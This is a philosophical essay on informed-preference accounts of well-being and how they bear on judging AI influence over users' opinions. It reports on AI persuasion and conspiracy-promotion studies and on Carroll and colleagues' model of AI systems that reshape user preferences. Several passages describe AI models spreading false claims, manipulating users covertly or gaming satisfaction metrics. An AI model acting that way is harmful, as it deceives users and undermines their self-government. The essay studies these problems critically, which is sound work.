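A fact can change what someone wants without being a reason to want anything different. Allan Gibbard made this objection in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). He described someone who enjoys dining with friends but would lose his appetite if he vividly pictured what was happening in their digestive tracts. If this accurate picture put him off for good, his desire to dine with friends would be irrational on Brandt's definition, which seems absurd. Gibbard also described an honest civil servant who would start taking bribes if he dwelt on everything the money could buy. He already knows what money buys, and thinking about it more vividly would only wear down his resistance.

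David Velleman argued in 1988 that there is no single ideally vivid way to represent a fact. A patient deciding whether to have an operation could read the success rate, study a surgeon's diagram or watch a film of the procedure. All three may be accurate, but the patient might want the operation after reading the statistics and refuse it after seeing the film. Brandt's definition requires one of these to be the ideal representation, but it is hard to say which without first deciding how much the blood in the film should matter.

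In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Adrian Piper argues that Brandt confused conditioning with deliberation. Conditioning changes desires by changing people's associations, whereas deliberation involves weighing considerations for and against. She thinks cognitive psychotherapy can at most separate psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, which is useful but doesn't show which desires are rational.

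Brandt has a partial answer, because he requires people to represent the information repeatedly, and shock wears off. Medical students usually get used to anatomy and go on eating with their friends. Repetition doesn't help with the civil servant, who may be more tempted the longer he thinks about the money.

Railton's version handles the dinner case better. The informed self may find the sight of people eating revolting, but it can still want the actual self to enjoy dinner and not think about digestion. Railton might accept some of what Gibbard found troubling about the bribe. He is defining what is good for a person in a non-moral sense, and he allows that some people may have interests in things the rest of us find wrong or repulsive. He would rather say that such desires are morally bad than insist that satisfying them could never benefit anyone.

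Even so, Gibbard and Velleman identify a problem for anyone who uses information to test an influence, because accurate information can itself be an influence. A record label could make Finley love jazz using only true stories told with great skill. Someone else could put Finley off jazz with true stories about musicians who died young of heroin addiction. If both sets of stories belong to full information, a definition of the informed preference also has to specify how vivid each set should be.

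### Comparing lives from one viewpoint

Even if everyone agreed on how to represent facts, a person might not be able to take in all the facts that matter. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable for this reason. To say which of several lives would be best for me, my informed self has to know what living each one would be like for me. But what some experiences are like depends partly on not having had certain others.

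His best-known example is a first kiss. A person could have had their first kiss with any of many people, and an advisor comparing these kisses has to know what each would have been like. But after a few of them, the advisor can no longer experience a kiss as someone who has never kissed anyone. The same problem can arise with whole lives. Part of living as an Amish person who has never known another way of life is not having the alternatives in mind, so an advisor who has sampled thousands of modern lives can't find out what that is like by spending a few years on an Amish farm.

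Sobel considered ways around this. The advisor could rely on reports from the different versions of me, but words may not convey what the experiences were like, and each version might use the words differently. Or the advisor could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But it is unclear what a person would be like after remembering many incompatible lives, or why that person's preferences should have authority over mine.

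Connie Rosati (1995) added that what a life is like depends on the character of the person who lives it. A year alone in a lighthouse is a different experience for a sociable person than for a hermit. An advisor with a definite character would understand some lives better than others. If the advisor had no particular character, I could reasonably ask why I should care what this stranger prefers.

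Railton anticipated part of the problem. He points out that people seem to have fairly definite answers to small questions about how learning something would change their desires. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A series of such small changes might add up to full information. But this works only if the order in which someone learns things doesn't affect the final result. Railton admits that this is a big "if", and the first kiss is a case where order does matter.

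Most endorsement tests need only a limited comparison. To judge Finley's late nights, an advisor has to know what Finley's mornings are like after eight hours of sleep and after five, and Finley has experienced both. The objection is much stronger against judgments about a whole way of life. Suppose someone has spent ten years with an AI companion and never looked for a partner. An informed judgment about this choice would require knowing what those ten years were like from the inside, and what a marriage would have been like for the different person they would have become.

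### Why idealize at all

All three accounts have to explain why informed desires should have more authority than actual ones. David Enoch pressed this question in *Why Idealize?* (2005) against subjectivism, the view that things are good for people because of their attitudes. He thought subjectivists who idealize those attitudes undermine their own view.

He used the example of a watch. If I want to know the time, it makes sense to replace a flat battery, because the time doesn't depend on my watch and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. But if the time simply were whatever my watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong, and I would have no reason to replace it. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good, it is puzzling why anyone would want to correct those desires before consulting them. Correction makes sense if the desires are a means of finding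 out about a good that exists independently of them, but subjectivists deny that there is such a good.

Subjectivists could say they idealize because actual desires give the wrong results, as with the high-school sweetheart. Enoch thought this was ad hoc, because someone who adjusts a theory until it gives the right answers is using some other standard to decide which answers are right. He made an exception for philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary thinking about value. Sobel notes that Brandt and Railton both presented their accounts in this spirit.

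Sobel replied that information has an obvious purpose for a subjectivist, which is to show people what they are choosing. He compared it to finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would have the person cleanse their palate between flavours, vary the order, and make sure the first spoonful doesn't taste of toothpaste. These precautions let the person taste each flavour as it is, but the person's liking still determines the favourite, so the tester needn't have any opinion about which flavour ought to win.

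In the same way, Sobel argues, a desire based on a false picture of something is in a sense not a desire for that thing as it really is. The woman wants a marriage to her sweetheart as she imagines it. If an accurate picture would destroy that desire, the marriage won't give her what she really wanted. The subjectivist needs to get the facts right about what the options would be like, and these facts can exist independently of anyone's desires even if value doesn't.

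Enoch also suggested that subjectivists should prefer actual desires because Railton wants to avoid an "intolerably alienating" account of a person's good, one that fails to engage the person. Sobel answers that people aren't usually alienated from a good just because they don't know about it yet. Travellers ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to refuse their advice because the resulting desires would feel foreign. Daniel's friend made a similar appeal when he took him to hear jazz.

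This is a convincing defence of information, but it supports less idealization than Brandt, Harsanyi and Railton use. It gives a reason to correct people's picture of the options, but not to make them more patient, kinder or better at mathematics unless they need this to understand what they are choosing. It also doesn't show that an advisor could form an accurate picture of every possible life. Sobel concedes that an idealization loses this rationale to the extent that it can't provide such a picture, which was the point of his 1994 objection. He still considers informed-desire accounts the most plausible theories of well-being.

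Enoch was not persuaded and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dorsey argues that critics and defenders have both overlooked how different the roles of idealization can be. On his view, subjectivists must idealize people's attitudes, but not in the way most of them think.

### Which informed self?

Different ways of improving a person's thinking may lead to different desires. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) discusses the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, the person would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealization. The process might add information, remove attitudes that the person doesn't endorse, make their attitudes more consistent, or increase their intelligence, willpower, dispassion or empathy. Carlsmith, who also worked on Anthropic's constitution, argues that different processes can give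 different answers and that nothing in the person need determine which process is right.

Elsa belongs to a cult, and two improved versions of her could disagree about whether to stay even if both knew all the facts. A more dispassionate Elsa might find the meetings ridiculous and leave, while a more empathetic Elsa might stay because the other members depend on her.

Letting Elsa choose the process raises the question of which version of her should choose. Different processes would turn the actual Elsa, $A$, into different versions of herself, $P_1(A), P_2(A), \ldots$. If $A$ chooses, her choice may rest on the ignorance or confusion that idealization is supposed to remove. If $P_1(A)$ chooses, someone has already decided that $P_1$ has authority. If all the versions have to agree, someone has to decide which processes to include.

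A subjectivist can't appeal to an independent fact about which process best discovers what is good for Elsa. On the view Carlsmith is discussing, the idealized attitudes make things valuable and don't merely detect value, as the words "and because" in his definition show. So the objection continues Enoch's. Sobel's answer narrows the choice by favouring processes that give people an accurate picture of their options, but the dispassionate and empathetic versions of Elsa may both have that.

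Carlsmith concludes that people can't always rely on hypothetical selves to tell them what to value, and at some point have to decide for themselves what sort of person to be. Horne reaches a similar conclusion. He considers a democratic solution and one modelled on trusteeship, but concludes that the actual self is completely free to choose which ideal self to give authority to.

This is an attractive picture of how reflective people deliberate. But it has a serious drawback as a basis for an endorsement test, because it returns the decision to the actual person, whose judgment was in doubt. If the cult taught Elsa to admire devotion, she may well choose the most devoted of her possible selves as her advisor.

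The same problem arises on a much larger scale for *coherent extrapolated volition*, a proposal about what a very powerful AI system should aim at. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that it should act on the wishes humanity would have if we knew more, had quicker minds, were "more the people we wished we were" and had "grown up farther together". In a simple case with the same structure as Ron's pneumonia, Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that understood Fred would see that he really wants box B.

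The conditions in this formula can conflict. The condition about knowledge could have come from Harsanyi, while the one about being the people we wish we were is closer to Frankfurt because it depends on higher-order desires. The condition about growing up together describes a social process, and a deliberative poll is a very short version of that process. A monk might wish he were more devout. Learning more history might weaken his faith, but becoming more like the person he wishes he were would strengthen it. The formula doesn't specify what his extrapolated volition is in that case.

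Yudkowsky's main safeguard is convergence. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains that the AI would repeat its predictions for humanity as a whole and look for the desires on which they converge. This is sensible, because an AI that acts only where the predictions agree is less likely to impose one group's values on everyone else. But agreement depends on which processes the AI uses to make the predictions. Agreement among a few similar processes is easy to find and proves little, and if the AI uses enough different ones, there may be almost nothing on which all the results agree.

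Yudkowsky also wrote that the AI should extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would wish it to. Like Horne, he leaves the choice of process to the people concerned. They could choose as they are now, with their present mistakes, or after extrapolation, in which case someone has to choose the process for that extrapolation too.

### The benevolent manipulator

These objections don't show that informed preferences are useless. Lonnie would be better off with water, and any sensible version of him would agree. But the three theories are about being better off, which is different from governing oneself. Brandt was defining rational desire, Railton a person's non-moral good, and Harsanyi a measure of utility for economics and ethics. Using their theories to judge influence goes beyond what they were intended for.

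Martin is fifty and spends most of his free time on the sofa. He has always disliked walking and has told his daughter more than once to stop nagging him about it. A fully informed Martin would want the actual Martin to want a long walk every day, because he would know how much more Martin would enjoy the next thirty years if he walked. His daughter knows this too. She secretly plays hypnotic recordings beside his bed while he sleeps, and after a month he wakes up wanting to go for a walk. Suppose the recordings have no other effects, so they give him no false beliefs and damage none of his abilities.

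Martin's new desire satisfies all three accounts. It would survive Brandt's therapy, since the facts about walking strongly support it. Railton's advisor wanted him to have it even before the recordings. Harsanyi extends the term "informed preferences" to any actual preference that agrees with what the person would prefer if informed, so Martin's desire qualifies even though he is no better informed than he was a month ago.

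The reason is easy to see if we write the test out. Let $D$ be a desire and $h$ the way in which it came about. A test based on Railton's account is

$$\text{pass}(D, h) \iff A^+ \text{ would want } A \text{ to have } D.$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $h$. If Martin's doctor had persuaded him with an honest account of heart disease, $D$ would be the same and he would pass for the same reason. Railton nearly makes this point with his example of Tad, another dehydrated traveller, who happens to want clear fluids. Tad recovers sooner than Lonnie because his wants match his interests. Railton allows that this match may be pure luck, which makes no difference to a theory of what is good for Tad.

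In the manipulation argument against structural accounts, the manipulator has to make the victim's higher-order attitudes fit the implanted desire. Martin's daughter only has to find out what he would want if he were informed and give him that desire, and the more accurate her estimate is, the more certain he is to pass the test.

A defender of full information could answer that Martin's informed self knows about the recordings, since Railton includes a person's history in what $A^+$ knows. We can then ask the informed Martin about the method as well as the desire. He might be outraged and want the actual Martin to reject a habit acquired this way. This improves the test, but it protects Martin's independence only as far as the informed Martin cares about it. If he would gladly accept a month of secret hypnosis in return for ten years of good health, the method passes the test too, even though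 whether Martin governed himself during that month doesn't depend on whether the exchange was worth making.

Shemmer's argument suggests another defence, because he requires that the actual person have some rational way to acquire the desire that the advisor recommends. This would exclude a desire that could only come from hypnosis. But Martin could have come to want a daily walk by listening to his doctor, so his desire meets Shemmer's condition even though his daughter used a different route.

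The test can also rule out an autonomous desire. Suppose someone took up running because they mistakenly thought it cures asthma. On Christman's account, their desire to run can still be autonomous. But if they hate running, an informed version of them would probably want them to take up swimming instead. Agreement with an informed preference is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for autonomy.

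Informed preferences do help to answer a different question in Anthropic's constitution, whether dependence on Claude is in a user's interest. Railton's theory was designed for questions of this kind. A user can autonomously develop a habit that is bad for them, and an informed advisor is well placed to say so. Using the same theory to justify changing the user is more dangerous. Anyone confident that they know what people would want if informed can describe almost any successful manipulation as helping people get it, which is close to what Berlin feared from rulers who appeal to people's "real" selves.

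### Elsa and Finley with all the facts

On a full-information account, the endorsement that counts is the one a person would give if fully informed. The informed person usually judges a desire by what it would be like to have it and act on it. How the desire arose is only one more fact for them to consider, and it may or may not change their judgment.

These accounts best explain why Daniel's early boredom shouldn't settle the matter. When he fell asleep at the concert, he didn't know what jazz sounds like to someone who has learned to listen. With that knowledge, he would have wanted to love it, just as the person in Sobel's example who doesn't eat pineapple would want it if fully informed.

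Elsa's love of jazz probably passes Railton's version of the test. Her informed self knows what the cult did, but also knows how much pleasure the music gives her now and how little it harms her. Unless the music brings back painful memories, her informed self probably has no reason to want her to lose the taste, though she would probably want her to leave the cult. The result also depends on whether we start from Elsa before or after the cult changed her. $A^+$ is built from $A$, so a cult that replaced her deepest values would have changed her informed self as well.

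Brandt's version is a little more sensitive to what the cult did. If Elsa loves jazz because she believes it is sacred, or because she associates it with the euphoria of the drugs, her love might fade as she repeatedly confronted the facts about the music and the drugs. It would survive if she has come to enjoy the music itself. Harsanyi would disregard anything she preferred while the drugs were affecting her judgment. He would also exclude the preferences of any members who at first only pretended to love jazz but ended up convincing themselves.

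Finley's love of jazz passes this test easily. The late-night watching probably fails, because an informed Finley would know how it affects the next day and would want the actual Finley to want to go to bed. The verdict doesn't depend on whether the recommender saved its most tempting clips for when Finley was tired. Staying up just as late with old records and no recommender would fail in the same way.

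Now suppose the platform does the reverse. It detects that Finley is short of sleep and shows slightly duller clips after midnight every night, until Finley loses interest in watching at that hour. Finley never finds out and thinks the habit wore off. An informed Finley would want this change, so the influence passes the test, although Finley had no more say in losing the habit than in acquiring it.

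## Estimating informed preferences

Nobody can interview a fully informed version of Finley, so an endorsement test based on a full-information account needs indirect evidence of what that version would want. Researchers can give people relevant information and see whether a changed preference persists. They can also estimate what someone would want if informed, and check whether the change moved the person's preference closer to that estimate.

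Suppose Joan drives to work and opposes a congestion charge her city is planning. She discusses it with a chatbot and ends up supporting it. If the chatbot persuaded her with invented figures about air pollution, her support should weaken when she learns the real ones. But if she had opposed the charge only because she didn't know it would pay for a bus to her suburb, her new view is probably closer to the one she would hold if informed.

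Neither result would show that Joan is right. Whether a city should charge drivers depends partly on what people value, so a fact-checker can't settle it. Even a factual belief can be true and still fail the test. The chatbot might cite a nonexistent study to convince Joan that the charge will reduce asthma. If she drops the belief when she learns that the study doesn't exist, the belief fails, even if the charge would reduce asthma. A false belief can also pass if the best evidence available at the time supports it.

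### Correcting what the AI told someone

The quickest procedure is to correct the AI's false claims, add the opposing facts it left out, and see how much of the change remains. This is a short form of Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, with one exposure to the facts instead of many. If $y_0$ is a person's opinion before the conversation, $y_1$ their opinion afterwards and $y_2$ their opinion after the correction, the share of the change that survives is

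$$s = \frac{y_2 - y_0}{y_1 - y_0}.$$

A value of 1 means that the whole change survives, and 0 means that the person has gone back to their earlier opinion.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a correction of this kind. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with an AI model. The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. When the model argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on average. The researchers then told these participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started. On average, none of the change survived, and $s$ was about −0.4.

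Participants' own ratings would have been misleading, because those who heard arguments for a conspiracy theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger than those who heard arguments against one, and their trust in AI rose more. The correction was more informative than these ratings. In a later experiment with newer models, corrections reversed the effect of arguments for conspiracy theories but left the effect of arguments against them intact.

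Why belief fell so far is less clear. Participants learned the facts at the same time as they learned that the AI had misled them, so some of the fall may have been a reaction to being misled. The facts would probably also have lowered belief among people who had never talked to the AI. Researchers could test this by giving the same facts to a group who skipped the first conversation. If both groups then hold the same opinion, the first conversation no longer makes a difference. If they don't, something about that conversation, such as how the AI framed the issue, is still affecting people even though they have the facts.

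Correcting false claims isn't enough, because an AI can also mislead people with true ones. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told the standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Clearly false statements fell from 23 to 6 percent of its claims in favour of conspiracy theories, but it still raised belief by 4.6 points. It apparently did this by emphasizing suggestive facts and leaving out context. Jones and Bergen mention selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation. The correction test doesn't require such a line, because it depends only on whether Joan's view would change if she also had the missing facts. But someone has to decide which facts are missing, and the city's transport department and its motorists' association would probably give her different lists.

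Some relevant information is also hard to put into words. A researcher could convey it by asking Finley to go to bed at eleven for one week and watch clips until two for another, and then ask which habit Finley wants to have.

### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and resources to consider it. The organisers first survey a random sample of citizens. They then give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups, and let them question experts who disagree with one another. Finally, they repeat the survey.

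A control group answers the same surveys without deliberating, which shows how much opinion would have changed anyway. For example, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll that compared 202 participants from across the United States with 273 controls.

Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization* reports on a recent poll in which 175 registered voters met in Philadelphia to discuss 65 proposals. Support for giving more visas to low-skilled workers rose from 25 to 50 percent, with large increases among both Democrats and Republicans. Support for free college tuition fell from 59 to 47 percent as participants considered the cost. The report mentions no control group, so news events or answering the same questions twice could explain some of these shifts, though probably not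 the doubling in support for visas.

The effects of deliberation may last. About a year after a national poll of more than 500 voters, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues found that participants' voting intentions differed significantly from those of a control group (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*).

A weekend of this kind comes closer to full information than a single correction does, because participants hear from several sides and can ask questions. But they don't respond only to information. A charming participant may persuade others with a weak argument, and someone who disagrees with everyone else may give up their opinion to avoid a quarrel. Experts also have to decide what goes into the briefing.

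In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used the results of four earlier polls to evaluate AI influence. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six AI models, either about a topic from those polls or, in the control group, about travel. Across 65 proposals, the views of people who discussed a poll topic tended to move in the same direction as those of the poll participants who had deliberated about it. The control group's views showed no such pattern.

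This is encouraging, but the comparison is between averages, and an AI can match the average shift while still affecting individuals differently. In the polls on American politics, deliberation brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but the AI conversations did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, though they didn't test this.

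Suppose deliberation would make Joan less hostile to the congestion charge and an enthusiastic cyclist less keen on it. Average support for the charge might not change. If a chatbot made both of them more extreme, the average might not change either, and the two kinds of influence would look the same.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, give another reason not to apply a group's average shift to each member. They analysed two large online polls covering 32 countries and measured how far people kept the same rank order, from the strongest opponent of a proposal to its strongest supporter. On more than 90 percent of the questions, deliberation changed this order more than repeating the survey did. If deliberation had added half a point to everyone's support, the order would have stayed the same.

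In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt propose that an AI's influence on a user should resemble the influence a deliberative poll would have had on them. They can't show this for any particular user, because nobody in the AI experiment also took part in the polls. They also warn that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They therefore treat a lack of correlation with the polls as a warning sign, and don't want companies to train models to maximize the correlation.

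### Predicting opinion from knowledge

Such polls are expensive, and nobody has run one on most topics people discuss with chatbots. A cheaper method uses ordinary surveys that measure people's opinions, backgrounds and knowledge. The researcher measures how opinion varies with knowledge among people with similar backgrounds, then predicts what each person would think if they knew as much as the best-informed people like them.

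In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels describes his 1996 study of presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, which compared people's actual votes with estimates of how they would have voted if "fully informed". On average, the probability that someone would vote for a given candidate differed from the informed estimate by about ten percentage points. Scott Althaus applied a similar method to more than forty policy attitudes.

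For an opinion on a numerical scale, the equation is

$$y_i = \alpha + \beta k_i + \gamma^{\top} x_i + \delta^{\top}(k_i x_i) + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $y_i$ is person $i$'s opinion, $k_i$ is their knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, and $x_i$ is a list of background characteristics such as age, income and religion. The interaction term $k_i x_i$ allows knowledge to affect different groups differently, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the rest of the equation doesn't explain. The informed estimate comes from setting $k_i$ to 1:

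$$\hat{y}_i^{*} = \hat{\alpha} + \hat{\beta} + (\hat{\gamma} + \hat{\delta})^{\top} x_i.$$

A researcher can then calculate how much closer an AI conversation brought someone to this estimate:

$$G_i = |y_{i,0} - \hat{y}_i^{*}| - |y_{i,1} - \hat{y}_i^{*}|.$$

A positive $G_i$ means that the person moved closer to the estimate, and a negative one means that they moved away.

Suppose a survey in Joan's city measures support for the congestion charge from 0 to 10. To keep the example short, the only background characteristic is whether someone drives to work ($d = 1$) or not ($d = 0$), and the fitted equation is

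$$\hat{y} = 4 + 3k - d - 2kd.$$

Among people who don't drive, predicted support rises from 4 for the least informed to 7 for the best informed. Among drivers it rises only from 3 to 4, perhaps because drivers who learn more about the charge also learn what it will cost them. Joan has a knowledge score of 0.5. Her support was 1 before she talked to the chatbot and 6 afterwards.

The informed estimate for a driver is 4. Joan was 3 points away from it before the conversation and is 2 points away now, so $G = 1$. The chatbot moved her past the estimate but left her closer to it.

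But this calculation ignores how Joan differs from a typical driver. The equation predicts support of 3.5 for a driver with her level of knowledge, but she started at 1, which is 2.5 points lower. If that gap would remain after she learned everything other drivers know, her informed opinion is 1.5.

| How the researcher treats Joan's extra hostility | Informed estimate | Distance before | Distance after | $G$ |
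|---|---|---|---|---|
| It would disappear with information | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| It would remain | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | −4 |

The same conversation now looks like a serious mistake. Joan's extra hostility could come from a misunderstanding about the charge, which information would correct, or from a firm belief that the poor should not pay more to use public roads, which information might not change. The researcher can't tell which from the survey, but could ask her. For an individual user, a conversation about her reasons may help more than a better equation. This problem affects estimates for large groups less, because individual differences partly cancel out.

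The method also assumes that knowledge itself explains why informed people think differently. People who know a lot about politics often enjoy arguing about it, had a different education, or hold values that led them to follow politics. If these traits explain their opinions, giving Joan the same knowledge would not give her the same views. Researchers can control only for traits they have measured. As a partial check, they can replace knowledge in the equation with something that shouldn't matter, such as the number of adults in the household. If this produces shifts of a similar size, the original shifts are probably not effects of information.

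A deliberative poll with a random control group largely avoids this problem, because the organisers decide who receives the information. But they also decide what information to provide. The statistical method involves a similar choice, because researchers have to decide what counts as knowledge. Surveys often test whether people recognise politicians or know which party controls the legislature, and Bartels used interviewers' impressions of how well informed people were. Someone could score highly on either measure without knowing anything about congestion charges, let alone having the complete knowledge of Railton's advisor.

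### Whether persuasive AI informs people

The largest study of AI persuasion gives mixed evidence on whether the changes of opinion that AI produces would last if people were better informed. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 AI models about a political issue. The models tried to persuade them of a particular position, using strategies such as telling stories, appealing to moral values, or presenting facts and evidence.

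Presenting facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy. It shifted people's views by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the researchers simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could. In general, models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. This seems encouraging for a full-information theorist, since people were apparently responding to information rather than to flattery or pressure.

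However, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. For example, when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. The average conversation in the study contained 5.6 factual claims, of which 16 percent, or about one, were inaccurate. In the most persuasive conditions, the average conversation contained 22.5 claims, of which 30 percent, or almost seven, were inaccurate.

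There would therefore be much more to correct after the most persuasive conversations. But correcting the false claims might not undo most of the change in opinion, because they don't seem to have been especially persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell slightly but its persuasiveness did not increase. If true and false claims persuade people about equally well, many participants would still have had plenty of accurate reasons for their new opinion after a correction. By contrast, nearly all the conspiracy theories in the correction experiments were false and had fewer true claims to support them.

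Hackenburg and colleagues also contacted some participants a month later and found that between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. This doesn't measure how much of the change would remain if participants were well informed, because a participant could keep a badly informed opinion after a month without coming across an opposing fact, or lose a well-informed one by forgetting the conversation.

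Two studies from November 2026 show why the accuracy of the information matters. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that provided facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points. When told to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterarguments, it reduced belief by only 3.8 points. Most of the change seems to have depended on evidence, which is a reason to expect it to last when people see more evidence.

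In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI assistants argued for assigned answers, some true and some false. In the final round, participants adopted the assigned answer 79 percent of the time, and true answers had no overall advantage over false ones. Participants were then 76 percent confident on average, but only 47 percent of their answers were correct. They probably felt well informed, so a researcher would have learned very little by asking them whether the conversation had informed them.

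### When an AI supplies the facts

An AI system would be a convenient source of corrections because it can answer each person's questions at almost no cost. But a system that can change people's opinions during the original conversation can also change them during the correction.

The experiment in which Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments shows how large this effect could be. Belief rose by 4.6 points among people assigned to hear the case for their conspiracy theory and fell by 11 points among those assigned to hear the case against it. This moved the two groups more than 15 points further apart, even though the model gave both mostly accurate information. If a researcher had used either conversation to inform people, their "informed" opinions would have depended heavily on the model's instructions. This is a practical example of Carlsmith's objection that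 different ways of improving someone's thinking can lead to different results.

People can't easily protect themselves against this, because they have little opportunity to check an AI's claims during a conversation. Using a different model for the correction may not help much either. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences in how their six models influenced people. All six may have given good information, but they may also have left out the same things, so agreement between models is weak evidence that a correction is complete.

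The problem would be worse if an AI also estimated the informed opinion. Kroner Dale and colleagues hope to test new models cheaply with simulated users, and to run experiments with real people only when a simulation produces unusual results. They plan to check the simulations against data from human participants. Without that check, they could miss a blind spot that the simulated users share with the model being tested.

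Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, worries that AI systems that frame choices for very many people could weaken those people's capacity to judge for themselves, even if the designers mean well. He recommends systems that ask questions and support open-ended inquiry. In a correction test, such a system would let Joan decide what she wants to know about the congestion charge instead of presenting a finished case. It would still influence her through the questions it chose, but she would have a better chance of noticing what was missing.

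Researchers can also measure the AI's effect directly. Supporters and opponents of the charge could agree on a list of facts before anyone knows which way the chatbot moved people. The researchers could then randomly assign drivers like Joan to discuss the list with an AI or to read it on paper. If average support is 6 after the discussion and 3 after reading, the AI's way of presenting the facts made a 3-point difference. The researchers still wouldn't know which figure is closer to what informed drivers would think.

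## Endorsement before and after a change

Joan opposed the congestion charge before she talked to the chatbot and supported it afterwards. If she only learned some facts, the earlier Joan might well have welcomed the change. But if the conversation also changed what she cares about, so that clean air now matters more to her than driving to work, the earlier Joan might call this manipulation, while the later Joan thinks she has matured a little. Both may have thought carefully, and more facts about the charge would not necessarily settle their disagreement.

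*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user called Alice who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Refusing would override an adult's decision about what to eat, but agreeing would ignore an instruction she gave for exactly this situation.

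The assistant may also have caused the disagreement. In another version of the story, its developers trained it to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt. She is truly satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues study such cases with a model they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that acts step by step. It has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The agent looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total score.

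Carroll and colleagues add a set $\Theta$ of states of mind the person could be in. A state of mind includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each state of mind $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same step can get different scores depending on $\theta$. The AI's actions can change which $\theta$ the person has.

Their main example is Bob, who has two possible states of mind. Natural Bob never wants the AI to show him conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a believer. Influenced Bob always wants to see them, even if he were to stop believing. At each step the AI can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The scores are:

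| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the AI shows him conspiracy theories for three steps. By his initial preferences, the total is

$$-100 - 100 - 100 = -300.$$

By the preferences he has at each moment, only the first step is bad, because he is a believer from then on:

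$$-100 + 100 + 100 = 100.$$

Doing nothing for three steps gives a total of 30 under either method, since Bob doesn't change. An AI that maximizes the score from his initial preferences therefore leaves him alone, while one that maximizes the score from his preferences at each moment turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Over only two steps, the second AI would also leave him alone, because influencing him would give a total of 0 and doing nothing would give 20.

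Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time come close to the moment-by-moment method, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. An AI that counted only Bob's final preferences would have even more reason to influence him. It would influence him even if it had only one step, because influenced Bob would rate that step +100, while natural Bob would rate inaction only +10.

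A defender of the moment-by-moment method could reply that the scores must be wrong. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad for natural Bob, he should score it low enough to outweigh all the later enjoyment. But influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could go on like this forever. Adding the scores also assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, which philosophers dispute.

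Bob's initial preferences give the better result here only because he starts out with sensible ones. If the AI first meets him as a believer, maximizing his initial preferences means keeping him a believer. If he stopped believing anyway, the AI would make him a believer again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

Initial preferences can also favour a change that the person comes to dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that follows his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would dislike the life once he had it.

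### Eight criteria and one set of numbers

Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria for what an AI should maximize when it can change people's preferences.

| Criterion | Whose preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Makes Bob a believer |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Favours any influence that leaves the person pleased enough |
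| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock preferences in, or make Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
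| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still favours clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Someone has to know which set is correct |
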